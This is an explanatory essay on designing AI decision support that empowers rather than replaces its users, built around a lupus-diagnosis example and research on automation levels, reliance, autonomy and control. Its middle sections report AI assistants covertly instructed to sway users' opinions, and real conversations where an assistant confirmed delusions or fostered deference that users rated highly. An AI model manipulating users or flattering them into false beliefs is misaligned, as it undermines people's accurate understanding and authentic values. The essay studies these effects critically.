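# Human empowerment as a design goal for AI decision support

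## Decision support, automation and the choice between assisting and replacing

Human empowerment, as a design goal for AI decision support, means building software that leaves people better able to understand, decide and bring about what they themselves value. A competing aim is to get the best decision out of the machine, regardless of the effect on the user's skill and judgement. Researchers in computing, aviation and medicine have argued over these two aims since about 1960, often under other names.

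A decision support system is software whose output helps a person make a decision. For example, a clinician might see a patient with weeks of tiredness, sore joints and a rash across the cheeks. The software processes the patient's record, the symptoms the clinician enters and the latest blood results, then outputs a suggested diagnosis of lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissue. It may also give a probability or list the findings that support the diagnosis. The clinician then accepts the suggestion, rejects it or orders another test, and is accountable for the outcome. The clinician is therefore the decision-maker and the patient is the person affected, and a tool can benefit one at the other's expense.

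The same model could run a system that advises a person or one that acts alone, depending on what happens after the output. *BehaviorSFT* (2025), a paper on training AI for clinical work, sets out a scale from 0 to 5. Its level 4 includes software that adjusts a patient's drug dose from live data for long periods with no human oversight. People set the limits on the dose but don't decide each adjustment. A similar scale in *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (2026) places recommendations to a human who "makes all decisions" near the bottom, one step above having no AI.

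American law makes roughly the same distinction. In 2016 Congress excluded certain decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, a category regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, 2026). One condition is that clinicians can "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they are not meant to rely primarily on it (Hardian Health, *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*). CITI Program, a training provider, summarises the rule as letting exempt software inform or influence a clinician's judgement but not replace or direct it. The exemption is narrower than the ordinary meaning of decision support. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that it does not cover software that analyses medical images, even though a radiologist may use the output only as advice.

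The FDA revised its guidance in January 2026 and, according to Hardian Health, now more explicitly permits software that offers a single recommendation. This change bears directly on the lupus case. How much independent judgement people exercise when the screen shows one name instead of five is an empirical question that statutory wording cannot settle.

### Levels and stages of automation

The usual vocabulary for these differences comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), who reviewed how a human operator and a computer can share the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. They described ten levels of automation, from a person who does the whole job to a computer that ignores the person. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) describes the lowest levels of this original scale as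 those where the human carries the process up to the point where the computer executes the decision. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published a tidier version in 2000, which Gawron (2019) reprints in *Automation in Aviation*. The middle column below paraphrases the 2000 version, and the right-hand column applies it to the clinician, with referral to a specialist as the example action.

| Level | What the computer does | In the lupus case |
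|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | The clinician works out the diagnosis and writes the referral |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | The screen lists every diagnosis that fits |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | The screen lists the three likeliest |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen shows "lupus" |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The software sends the referral after a click |
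| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The referral goes out in an hour unless the clinician cancels it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The clinician gets a notice of the referral |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The clinician learns of the referral by looking it up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides | The clinician gets a notice only if the program's rules call for one |
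| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The patient goes to the specialist with no clinician involved |

The clinician's tool is at level 4. Adding a button that sends the referral would move it to level 5. This small software change might greatly affect how carefully a busy person reads the screen.

A single number doesn't show how automation varies within a task, though. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also split the work into four stages that designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. The lupus software fetches the record and the blood results by itself, so acquisition is highly automated apart from the symptoms the clinician types in. Analysis is more automated still, since the clinician never sees the calculation. Only the choice is at level 4. The action is at level 1, because the clinician writes the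 referral by hand. Another tool could fetch and chart the same results without naming a disease, and be just as automated in the first two stages while leaving the choice entirely to the clinician.

The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers experiments on AI that gives reasons for its output. Many of the systems tested were at levels 4 and 5, automating the whole analysis and leaving people only to agree or disagree with a recommendation. The survey argues that designers should instead first ask which parts of a task need automating, then choose a level for each. Much of the evidence on whether AI assistance works therefore concerns one form of assistance, in which the machine proposes an answer and the person accepts or rejects it.

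Sheridan later wrote that the ten levels "have been taken more seriously than were expected". Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence: Reliable, Safe & Trustworthy*, quotes the remark while arguing for a two-dimensional scheme in which human control and automation can both be high. The levels are still a useful vocabulary, but they don't show what a person gains or loses at each step.

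### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

A clinician who is free to refuse a system's suggestions may refuse a good one. Rejecting correct output is called under-reliance, and accepting incorrect output is called over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews how researchers measure both errors and describes the ability that would prevent them, which is to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

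Either error is easier to detect in an experiment that records the person's answer before showing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses these first answers to sort the cases in which only the person or only the AI was right.

| Who was right at first | The clinician's view prevails | The software's view prevails |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
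| The software | Under-reliance | Correct reliance on AI |

When the clinician's first diagnosis is lupus and the software also suggests lupus, the result can't show whether the clinician relied on the software, because the clinician would have said lupus anyway. The method also fails when a tool shows its suggestion as soon as the record opens, because the clinician has not yet given a first answer to compare. A hospital may therefore be unable to detect either error from its own logs.

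How often people follow an AI's advice does not show how accurate their decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two times in three and a person who follows it two times in three. If the task is to decide whether each of thirty patients has lupus, the software is right about twenty of them and the clinician follows it for twenty. If the clinician follows all twenty correct answers and overrides the ten wrong ones, all thirty patients get the right answer. If the clinician instead overrides ten correct answers and follows the other ten correct answers and all ten wrong ones, only ten patients do. Accuracy is 100% in the first case and 33.3% in the second, although the rate of agreement is the same.

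A more basic dispute concerns what counts as an error. The definitions above grade each decision by how it turned out. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and finds it unsatisfactory because nobody knows the outcome when the decision has to be made. The paper's alternative, strategy-graded reliance, asks whether the person deferred to the AI when the AI could be expected to do better. Suppose the software is right in 90 of 100 cases, the clinician alone is right in 70, and the clinician cannot tell which ten cases the software gets wrong. Always following the software is then a sound strategy, but it produces ten instances of over-reliance when graded by outcome. The strategy-graded standard is fairer to the clinician, but a clinician who meets it perfectly in this example has in effect handed the decision to the software. The standard therefore cannot test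 whether a tool supports a decision-maker or has replaced one.

People both over-rely and under-rely on AI advice, and over-reliance is not always the more common error. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions with two AI systems to consult. They missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from correct advice, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out correct. Under-reliance rose to 64.5% when one of the two systems backed a team's wrong answer, and over-reliance rose above 10% when both systems agreed on a wrong answer. These rates will not carry over to a clinic, but the pattern is plausible in any setting where people treat a second opinion as confirmation. Under-reliance can also cause serious harm. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis,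 which could lead to preventable deaths.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgement. It is one cause of over-reliance, which is the error in a particular case. According to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, the FDA's 2026 guidance warns that the bias can affect clinicians, especially under time pressure, and software for time-critical decisions remains a regulated device. It is unclear whether expertise protects against the bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* found conflicting results in studies of level 4 systems on whether domain experts show it.

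### Emulating people and extending them

All this assumes that a person should stay involved in the decision. The argument for this dates from the early years of computing, when some researchers were writing programs to do human tasks and others wanted machines to help people do them.

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) favoured using computers to assist human thinking, though he was sympathetic to the goal of replacing it. He had tracked his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding data, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements. In one case he needed several hours of calculation to make six experiments comparable, then only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. He was the only subject and said that the sample was inadequate. He proposed that people would set goals, form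 hypotheses, choose criteria and judge results, while the machine did the routine work in between. The machine would also do what diagnosis and pattern-matching it could, but with "a clearly secondary status" in those areas.

The clinician's tool nearly reverses that arrangement. It supplies the hypothesis, a task Licklider gave to the person, and leaves the clinician the clerical work of typing in symptoms. Licklider described something similar in some large computer systems, where the remaining operators mostly did whatever had proved infeasible to automate. He suggested calling such systems "humanly extended machines".

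*Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) gave the extending camp its fullest early definition. Augmenting a person's intellect meant increasing their capability to approach a complex problem, understand it as their needs required, and derive solutions. In Engelbart's example, an architect at a screen sketches a building on a hillside, and the computer, which he calls a "clerk", redraws the view, keeps the lists and works out that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. In terms of the four stages, analysis is highly automated, but the clerk never proposes a building and the architect makes the choice. Engelbart also counted training among the means of augmentation, alongside artifacts, language and methods, so he aimed to improve a trained person together with their tools. A tool that let the training lapse could therefore weaken the whole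 system even while its own output improved.

Licklider mentions one result from researchers trying to emulate human thinking, a geometry program by Herbert Gelernter that proved theorems at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students and made similar mistakes. He thought it entirely possible that machines would in time outdo the human brain at most of its functions, and he expected people and computers to work in partnership until then, which might be 10 years or 500. His argument for partnership was largely that people and computers were, for the time being, good at different things.

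Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, makes a different argument for assisting people, based on what users want. In 1997 he debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, who wanted software agents that use information about a user's interests to take the initiative. Shneiderman wanted users to understand and control their software, as he recalls in Issues in Science and Technology's *Human-Centered AI*. Shneiderman (2020), *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence: Three Fresh Ideas*, calls for a shift "from emulating humans to empowering people". He does not dismiss emulation as science, but on the page for his book *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2022) he says designers go astray when they apply its lessons to products, where many users want control, confidence in their own abilities and respect for their responsibility. Users would still want these things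 if the machine became better at the task, so this argument is sturdier than Licklider's. It is also less complete, because Shneiderman supports it with disasters such as the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which show that badly designed automation kills people but not that a person with a tool will outperform a well-tested machine working alone.

Even if a clinician gets more diagnoses right with the software than without it, the software may not have empowered the clinician. To judge whether it has, we need to know what empowerment is, if it is more than a better score. We also need to know how designers can build for it when the quickest way to raise the score may be to display a diagnosis, such as lupus, and how to tell empowerment from dependence. That last question is still difficult decades after Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983), because a clinician who can no longer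 manage without the software will also score well while it is running.

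## What it means to empower a decision-maker

The community psychologist Julian Rappaport defined empowerment as a process in which individuals or groups "gain mastery over issues of concern to them". Marc Zimmerman, who developed a psychological theory of empowerment, wrote of people who "gain understanding and control over personal, social, economic, or political forces" so that they can act to improve their lives. By either definition, the lupus software empowers the clinician only if the clinician comes to understand more or gains more control over the situation.

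As a goal for decision support, empowerment also has to serve values that are the person's own, because someone could become very effective at pursuing aims they had absorbed from the tool without noticing. (Some AI researchers also use "empowerment" for a mathematical quantity, measured in bits, that reflects how much an agent's actions can influence later states of the world, whatever the agent values.)

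### Four distinctions

*Empowerment in HCI* (Schneider, Eiband and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 54 papers on human-computer interaction (HCI) that used the words "empower" or "empowerment". The words had quite different meanings across the papers, and the review classified these meanings along four dimensions.

One distinction is between power-to, the ability to do something, and power-over, a relation in which one party can get another to do what they otherwise wouldn't. The lupus software gives the clinician power-to if it lets them detect a disease they would have missed. Schneider and colleagues treat power-to as the simpler kind, since one person can gain it without anyone else losing any.

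Hospital managers who can see every suggestion a system makes can also see which doctors override it. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) gives the example of NarxCare, which predicts whether a patient who requests opioids might be addicted to them. Doctors who prescribe more than the system advises are labelled overprescribers, and may lose their licence or face prosecution. They have more information and may still disagree with the software, but the authorities have gained a good deal of power over them. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) makes the general point that keeping the final choice does not by itself establish control.

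Schneider and colleagues also separate feeling, knowing and doing. A person may feel more capable, understand more, or get more done without the other two. Their clearest example of feeling without the rest is a set of exercise video games in which people with mobility disabilities competed against able-bodied players. The designers used "hidden balancing", such as multiplying some players' scores. Many players didn't notice, and their self-esteem rose as they won more often without playing any differently.

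Something similar could happen to the clinician without any trickery. Suppose the clinician accepts the software's suggestions for a year, most of them turn out to be right, and the clinician comes to feel like a better diagnostician, even though the improvement came only from using the software. If it went offline, the clinician would diagnose no better than a year earlier but would be more confident. The reverse is also possible: a clinician who has learned a lot from the tool may feel less confident after seeing how many cases they used to get wrong.

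This is a reason to be cautious about studies that ask people whether AI has empowered them. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, who consistently linked sustained use to gains in their own agency. This helps explain why people keep using chatbots, but it is weak evidence about what they can now do. Radboud University's research project *AI-enabled decision making and the experience of empowerment*, which began in July 2026, accordingly treats "empowering" AI and the experience of "being empowered" as separate things to study.

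Empowerment can also be transient or persistent. A prosthesis helps only while the person wears it, whereas an educational game may teach a lasting skill. The lupus tool's effect is transient if the clinician diagnoses better only while using it, and persistent if, after fifty cases of reading which findings supported the suggestion, the clinician can recognise the pattern without it. Transient help is not generally less valuable, but designers who want a lasting effect have to measure it separately, because good performance with the tool doesn't guarantee it. In two controlled problem-solving studies, *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found that people who kept thinking for themselves while using AI did better afterwards without it, although the design could not establish that the thinking was the cause.

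The last distinction is who does the designing. Researchers with an expert mindset determine from the outside what people need. Those with a participatory mindset bring these people in as co-creators, because they believe nobody can simply hand power to someone else. A vendor that builds the lupus tool from hospital records and sells it to managers is taking the expert approach. Clinicians involved in the design might have asked for a list of findings instead of a disease name, or they might equally have asked for the name because it is faster. Schneider and colleagues recommend balancing the two mindsets, partly because experts know things that users don't.

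### Competence and authentic values

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez offer an account of what the clinician stands to lose, which these distinctions don't explain. They start from autonomy, the ability to decide and act by values that are significantly one's own, and look at it within a single domain of skill, such as diagnosis. A clinician could lose autonomy there and keep it everywhere else. They divide this autonomy into skilled competence, which is the ability to make informed judgements in the domain, and authentic values, which means that the aims behind those judgements are the person's own.

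A person's competence can fail at a particular moment even when their skills are intact. Buijsman and colleagues compare AI with a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner. Radiologists know what makes a scan unreliable, so they pause when they see that a patient isn't holding their breath. AI errors also follow patterns, for instance occurring on cases unlike the training data, but usually nothing on the screen marks such a case. A diagnosis of "lupus" looks the same whether the patient is typical or very unusual. The clinician then lacks what they need for metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, including sensing when to doubt.

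The strength of this argument depends on what the clinician would have done without the tool. An opaque tool that catches a disease the clinician would have missed doesn't make the clinician less competent. The loss is clearest when a clinician had the right answer and gave it up because the screen showed no reason to doubt the tool.

Competence can also decline over time. The familiar worry is deskilling, where people lose a skill because they let a machine do the work. Buijsman and colleagues add that people may never acquire the skill at all. They also describe a decline that is easier to overlook, where people lose confidence in their own unaided judgement. A clinician might still be able to see that the rash doesn't fit lupus but no longer trust that judgement enough to act on it.

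They don't regard every such loss as a problem. A programmer who gets worse at writing code alone may be better off if the programmer and the AI together produce better code. They worry about people losing the capacity to make decisions, or losing control over their own values.

A person can act against their values without meaning to. Buijsman and colleagues describe a hiring manager who is committed to fairness but unknowingly uses a biased filter to cut 250 applicants to a handful. The manager's values haven't changed, so learning about the bias would be enough for them to see that something had gone wrong. The problem is harder to recognize when the values themselves change. Suppose the lupus software learned from the records of a hospital that was short of specialists, so it rarely suggests referral for mild symptoms. After a year, the clinician has come to feel that tiredness and sore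 joints don't deserve a specialist's time. Unless the clinician notices this change, they can't consider whether to endorse or reject it.

Such a shift in values is also hard to undo. People tend to notice a lost skill when they try the task alone, and practice may restore it. Working alone doesn't reveal a changed value, because the person now judges their decisions by the new standard. If they do find out, they may be torn between the old values and the new ones. If a whole profession has used the same tool, it may be hard for anyone to tell which values came from where.

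Authenticity is the weak point, because Buijsman and colleagues concede that philosophers disagree about what makes a change of values authentic. They propose only a minimum condition, that the person must in principle be able to become aware of the change. Medical school also changes people's values, often without their noticing, and few would call every doctor's values inauthentic for that reason. But medical students have many teachers who disagree with each other, and such disagreement is one of the ordinary ways people discover a slant in their own values. A single system that gives every clinician the same slant removes this way of discovering it.

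### Evidence that a tool can shift its user's views

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested whether software can change people's views without their noticing. They recruited 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The other two had a writing assistant that suggested how the text might continue whenever they paused. It ran on GPT-3, a language model that was already dated when the study appeared. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media was good for society in one group and bad in the other.

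Participants with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue the side it favoured. Laziness doesn't explain all of this, because they wrote 63% of their sentences themselves and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant. The effect was also smaller but still clear among those who spent four to six minutes on the post. In a later survey, 45% of participants whose assistant had praised social media called it good for society, compared with 35% of the control group.

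Few noticed the slant. Among participants whose own view matched the assistant's, 10% said that its suggestions were unbalanced, and among those who disagreed with it the figure was 30%. There is a further detail that bears closely on the argument about authenticity. Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for people's opinions before the task, so as not to commit them to a position, and instead asked afterwards what they had believed beforehand. The assistant had shifted those answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation. Some people seem to have misremembered their starting point, which would make it harder for them to tell that they had moved. (It also makes the 10% and 30% figures less exact, since they depend on those same recollections.)

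The experiment is a limited model of the clinic. The bias was deliberately strong, and few people have entrenched views on the topic. The survey came minutes after the writing, so it can't show whether the change in opinions lasted. The effect on opinions was also small by the usual statistical standards.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a larger follow-up, strengthens the result. It reports two experiments with 2,582 people on topics including the death penalty and voting rights for felons, and its abstract states that the interactive assistant influenced participants more than the same suggestions presented as static text. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, participants moved almost half a point towards the AI's position on a five-point scale, even if they accepted none of its suggestions. Warnings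 before or after the task made no difference, and Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, is quoted as saying that "nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

The failed warnings suggest that disclosure may not protect authenticity. A person can know that a tool is biased and still be unable to detect how it has changed their opinion. Reading alone can also have this effect. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that people who read an AI-generated summary above their search results ended up closer to its stance than people who saw no summary.

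The closest evidence to the clinician's situation is an experiment by Vicente and Matute that Buijsman and colleagues describe. Participants who classified medical images with help from a biased AI went on to make more errors without it than people who had never used it. That is a bias in perception, not a change in what participants cared about. These studies include no evidence that a professional's values drift over months of use, and Buijsman and colleagues present the idea that small shifts accumulate as a hypothesis.

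### Disempowerment in real conversations

Experiments show what can happen under conditions that researchers arrange. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines ordinary use, analysing 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, an AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. The paper lists Anthropic, which makes Claude, as the affiliation of two of its four authors.

"Who's in Charge? Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World LLM Usage" defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't match their values. Its example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince this person that the forest is scrubland. It might instead describe the forest accurately but pressure the person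 to rank economic need above the forest they care about. Or the person might understand the facts and hold to their own values, but send a public comment drafted by the assistant that misstates their position.

Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One version of Claude filtered out conversations where disempowerment was hardly relevant, such as purely technical ones. A stronger version rated the potential for disempowerment in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. It also looked for signs that harm had followed, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief. The rates of severe potential below are from Anthropic's summary of the study.

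| Kind of distortion | A severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI confirms a user's delusion | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 0.048% of conversations |
| Value judgement | The user routinely leaves moral judgement to the AI | 1 in 2,100 | None detected |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions across their life | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% of conversations |

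Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health, but in fewer than 1% of those on software. Although the overall rates are low, if an assistant held 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort someone's view of reality.

These figures are rough. The model's ratings fell within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, but the scale has only four levels, so rating a severe case "moderate" counts as close agreement. Anthropic's chart puts moderate reality distortion at about 1 in 245 conversations. If a tenth of those were actually severe, the severe rate would rise by about half. The researchers also looked at each conversation separately, so they would miss someone who sent a message Claude had drafted and regretted it a week later, unless that person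 came back to say so.

The users' ratings are probably the most useful finding for designers. People gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Approval stayed high when they had adopted a false belief and seemingly acted on it, but fell below average when there were signs that they had acted against their values or made judgments that were not authentically their own. A company that trained its assistant to maximise approval could therefore make disempowerment worse without intending to. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model of the kind developers use to steer training, using prompts they had Claude generate to invite disempowering answers. The model did not discourage such answers, though it did not encourage them much either.

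Most of these users asked the AI what they should do and took its answer without being pressured. Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference as disempowering in itself, since people reasonably defer to doctors. They consider it disempowering when it leads a person to hold false beliefs, adopt values that aren't their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values.

Sharma and colleagues' definition differs from Buijsman and colleagues' view because it concerns outcomes rather than capacities. For example, a clinician might accept correct suggestions of lupus for years without thinking about them. By Sharma and colleagues' definition, nothing has gone wrong, because the clinician's beliefs are true and the referrals do what the clinician wants for the patients. Buijsman and colleagues would say that the clinician is gradually losing competence.

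Sharma and colleagues say that losing the ability to navigate by the stars does not disempower someone who has GPS, but they make an exception for skills that a person needs to see the world accurately or act on their values. The ability to recognise a wrong diagnosis is surely one of these skills. Even so, under a definition based only on outcomes, a machine that was always right and left its user with nothing to do would not count as disempowering. Assessments of decision support must therefore consider the user's capacities as well as outcomes.

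### Why it might be worth having

Many researchers take the value of empowerment for granted. *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 161 papers on agency and autonomy, which are closely related ideas. In 57 of them, the reason for valuing agency or autonomy was implicit or unclear. Ninety valued them for their benefits to the user, such as health or satisfaction with life, and 21 treated them as good in themselves.

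The most practical reason to empower decision-makers is that they may decide better. A clinician who understands the case can catch the software's mistakes and cope when it is down. But this reason depends on evidence, and if the software alone proved more accurate than the clinician with the software, the goal of better decisions would favor removing the clinician.

Responsibility is a different kind of reason to empower clinicians. They answer for the diagnosis, and it is unfair to blame someone for a decision they had no real means of understanding or refusing. This would be true even if the software were very accurate, because some patients would still come to harm and someone would have to explain why. A hospital could fix the unfairness by giving clinicians the means to judge the software's suggestions, but the law could also fix it without empowering anyone, by moving the blame to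 the manufacturer.

The best-known philosophical support for valuing empowerment in itself comes from the capability approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, which judges how well people are doing by what they are really able to do and be. Sen's standard example compares a person who is fasting with one who is starving. Both go without food, but only the person fasting could have eaten. Two clinicians who accept the same correct suggestion can differ in the same way if only one of them could have rejected it. Sen also distrusted reported satisfaction as a measure of well-being, since people with few options often learn to want little. The approval from Claude users suggests similar caution about ratings.

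Schneider and colleagues recommend the capability approach to designers and note that none of the 54 papers they reviewed mentioned it. Nussbaum argues that everyone should have a minimum level of certain central capabilities, including practical reason, which is the ability to form a view of what is good and plan one's life by it. Deciding what to do about one's own lupus is much closer to practical reason than diagnosing lupus in a patient is, so the approach arguably supports a tool that helps the patient choose a treatment more strongly than one that preserves the clinician's skill. A patient may reasonably care more about getting the right diagnosis than about whose judgement produced it.

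### Whether the word means anything

A sceptic could argue, with plenty of support, that "empowerment" is too vague to guide design and mostly useful for advertising. Schneider and colleagues quote Microsoft's aim to "empower every person and every organization on the planet to achieve more", along with similar lines from Facebook, Twitter and Tumblr. Academic usage is not much clearer. Most of the papers Schneider and colleagues reviewed never defined power, and few tried to evaluate whether anyone had gained any. Bennett and colleagues found that researchers used "autonomy" and "agency" interchangeably, for anything from the sense of having caused an event to living by one's values. Rappaport himself compared empowerment to obscenity, which people recognise when they see it but have trouble defining.

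Empowerment can have several meanings and still be a useful concept. Zimmerman thought a single universal measure would be a mistake, because empowerment differs between people and places. Claims become misleading when someone offers evidence for one meaning and claims another. For example, a vendor might show that clinicians make more correct diagnoses while the software is running, then advertise that it produces better diagnosticians. The evidence shows a temporary gain in what clinicians do, but the advertisement claims a lasting gain in what they know. A claim to empower is worth testing only if it specifies four things.

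| What to specify | A version too vague to test | A version for the lupus tool |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains power | "Users" | Junior doctors in a general clinic, with results for patients reported separately |
| To do what | "Make better decisions" | Recognise lupus, and reject the software's suggestion when it is wrong |
| For how long | Nothing stated | While the software is running, and six months later without it |
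| Judged by whom | "Customers love it" | Specialists who don't know which doctors had the software |

The choice of judge is the hardest of these to get right. Specialists can test whether the junior doctors have become more skilled, but they can't tell whether the doctors' reasons for referring a patient are still their own. The doctors would have to judge that for themselves, and the writing experiments suggest that they might misremember what they used to think. They could check their memories against a written record from before the software arrived. Science News reports that Naaman does this on a small scale, turning to AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts so that he knows the initial idea is his.

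## Control: keeping the decision in the person's hands

A clinician who rereads old notes and finds that the lupus software has changed their reasons for referring patients still needs a way to act on it. They might switch the software off for the next patient, change its settings, or make the referral whatever the screen shows. Control here means the decision-maker's ability, in practice, to start, steer, change, refuse or stop what a system does. The definition includes "in practice" because designers and lawmakers can easily give people buttons and rights they can't use.

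### Two axes instead of one

Shneiderman plots human control and computer automation on separate axes, which gives four quadrants. He rejects the trade-off in the ten-level scale of automation, which implies that more automation means less human control. He uses pain relief for hospital patients to show how designers could build the same product to fit any quadrant.

| Human control | Automation | Shneiderman's examples | A pain-relief design |
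|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | A drip bag delivers a fixed amount of morphine |
| Low | High | Airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers | A machine sets the dose from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors |
| High | Low | Cycling, playing the piano, baking | The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose, and a lock then blocks another for 6 to 10 minutes |
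| High | High | Thermostats, lifts, digital cameras | The patient squeezes a trigger, and software works out a suitable dose for that patient |

The trigger is there because sensors can't measure how much pain someone feels. Shneiderman doesn't want every product in the bottom row, though. An airbag must deploy before the driver could make a decision, and people who play the piano mostly want to play it themselves. He recommends high control with high automation for complex tasks that people don't yet understand well and that vary with the circumstances. Where conditions become standard, as in a lift shaft, the computer can do more of the work.

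He also marks a danger zone at each extreme. His main example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner with software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a pilot's command. It relied on a single sensor to measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. According to Shneiderman, the designers believed the system could not fail, so they left it out of the user manual and pilots were not trained to override it. Two crashes killed 346 people. Buijsman and colleagues add that the pilots didn't know what was failing or how to correct it.

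A second sensor, a page in the manual and a training session would have given the pilots much more control without making the aircraft any less automated. "Excessive automation" is therefore arguably the wrong name for the problem, and the case is better evidence for treating automation and human control as separate axes than for limiting automation.

Too much human control lets people make deadly mistakes. To prevent them, railways use systems that stop drivers from taking curves too fast, and aircraft makers lock the reverse thrusters until a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground. In *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, Shneiderman (2022) raises the harder question of whether cars should be unable to go more than 20 miles per hour over the speed limit, and leaves it open. Such a limit would save many lives, but it would slow down a parent racing an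 injured child to hospital. Asking drivers what they want can't settle the question, because the limit would mostly protect people other than the drivers whose control it reduces.

### Whether both can be high at once

A person and a machine cannot both control a single decision, such as how wide to open a camera's aperture for one photograph. Shneiderman's designs avoid this conflict by dividing the task. The photographer chooses the composition, the zoom and the moment, while the camera sets the aperture, focus and colour balance. Driving can be divided in a similar way. A person might choose the route and take over completely when an ambulance approaches, but leave parking to the car.

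Designers can also divide control by timescale. A thermostat runs the heating minute by minute, while the resident sets the temperature for the day. In aviation, automatic systems adjust the engines every millisecond, pilots fly the plane minute by minute, ground controllers and airline managers change flight plans hour by hour, and managers plan maintenance week by week.

So the old trade-off returns within each part of the task, which only one party controls. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke reach a similar conclusion in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, using the one-dimensional scale but giving each stage of a decision its own level of automation. A sceptic could say that the second axis only adds an average over the parts.

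Automation can take away choices people may never have wanted while giving them more control over the result, which the one-dimensional scale can't represent. A resident who no longer tends the boiler makes fewer decisions about heating than one who does, but gets the temperature they want more reliably. Surgical robots let surgeons make more precise incisions in organs that are hard to reach.

Whether the person has high control depends on which parts of the decision they keep. Suppose the lupus software fetches the results, weighs them and names the disease, while the clinician chooses the specialist, the date and the wording of the letter. The clinician makes more decisions than the software but has lost the most important one. If the software charted the results and the clinician named the disease, the clinician would keep that decision. They cannot both settle whether this patient has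 lupus, however the work is divided.

Shneiderman acknowledges that researchers still need objective measures of control and autonomy. Without them, a vendor can place almost any product in the favoured quadrant by choosing which parts to count. Designers can also misplace a product in good faith. Holmberg and colleagues argue that designers often automate a person's analysis when they only meant to support it.

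### Choosing when help comes and what it aims at

The simplest form of control is deciding whether to have help at all. Drivers have this control when they can choose between parking the car themselves and letting it park. The clinician could have it too if the software showed no suggestion until they clicked "suggest a diagnosis". They would then meet each patient without a disease name already on the screen, which matters because a wrong suggestion can sway people. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) found this effect when participants judged defendants with support from a supposed AI system.

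Help on request fails when people don't realise they need it. A clinician who is sure a patient has a viral infection won't ask the software for help, even if it would have caught the patient's lupus. Hospitals use automatic alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because waiting for someone to ask could delay its detection. A designer who wants the benefits of both approaches could let the software interrupt only for dangerous conditions, but somebody then has to decide what counts as dangerous.

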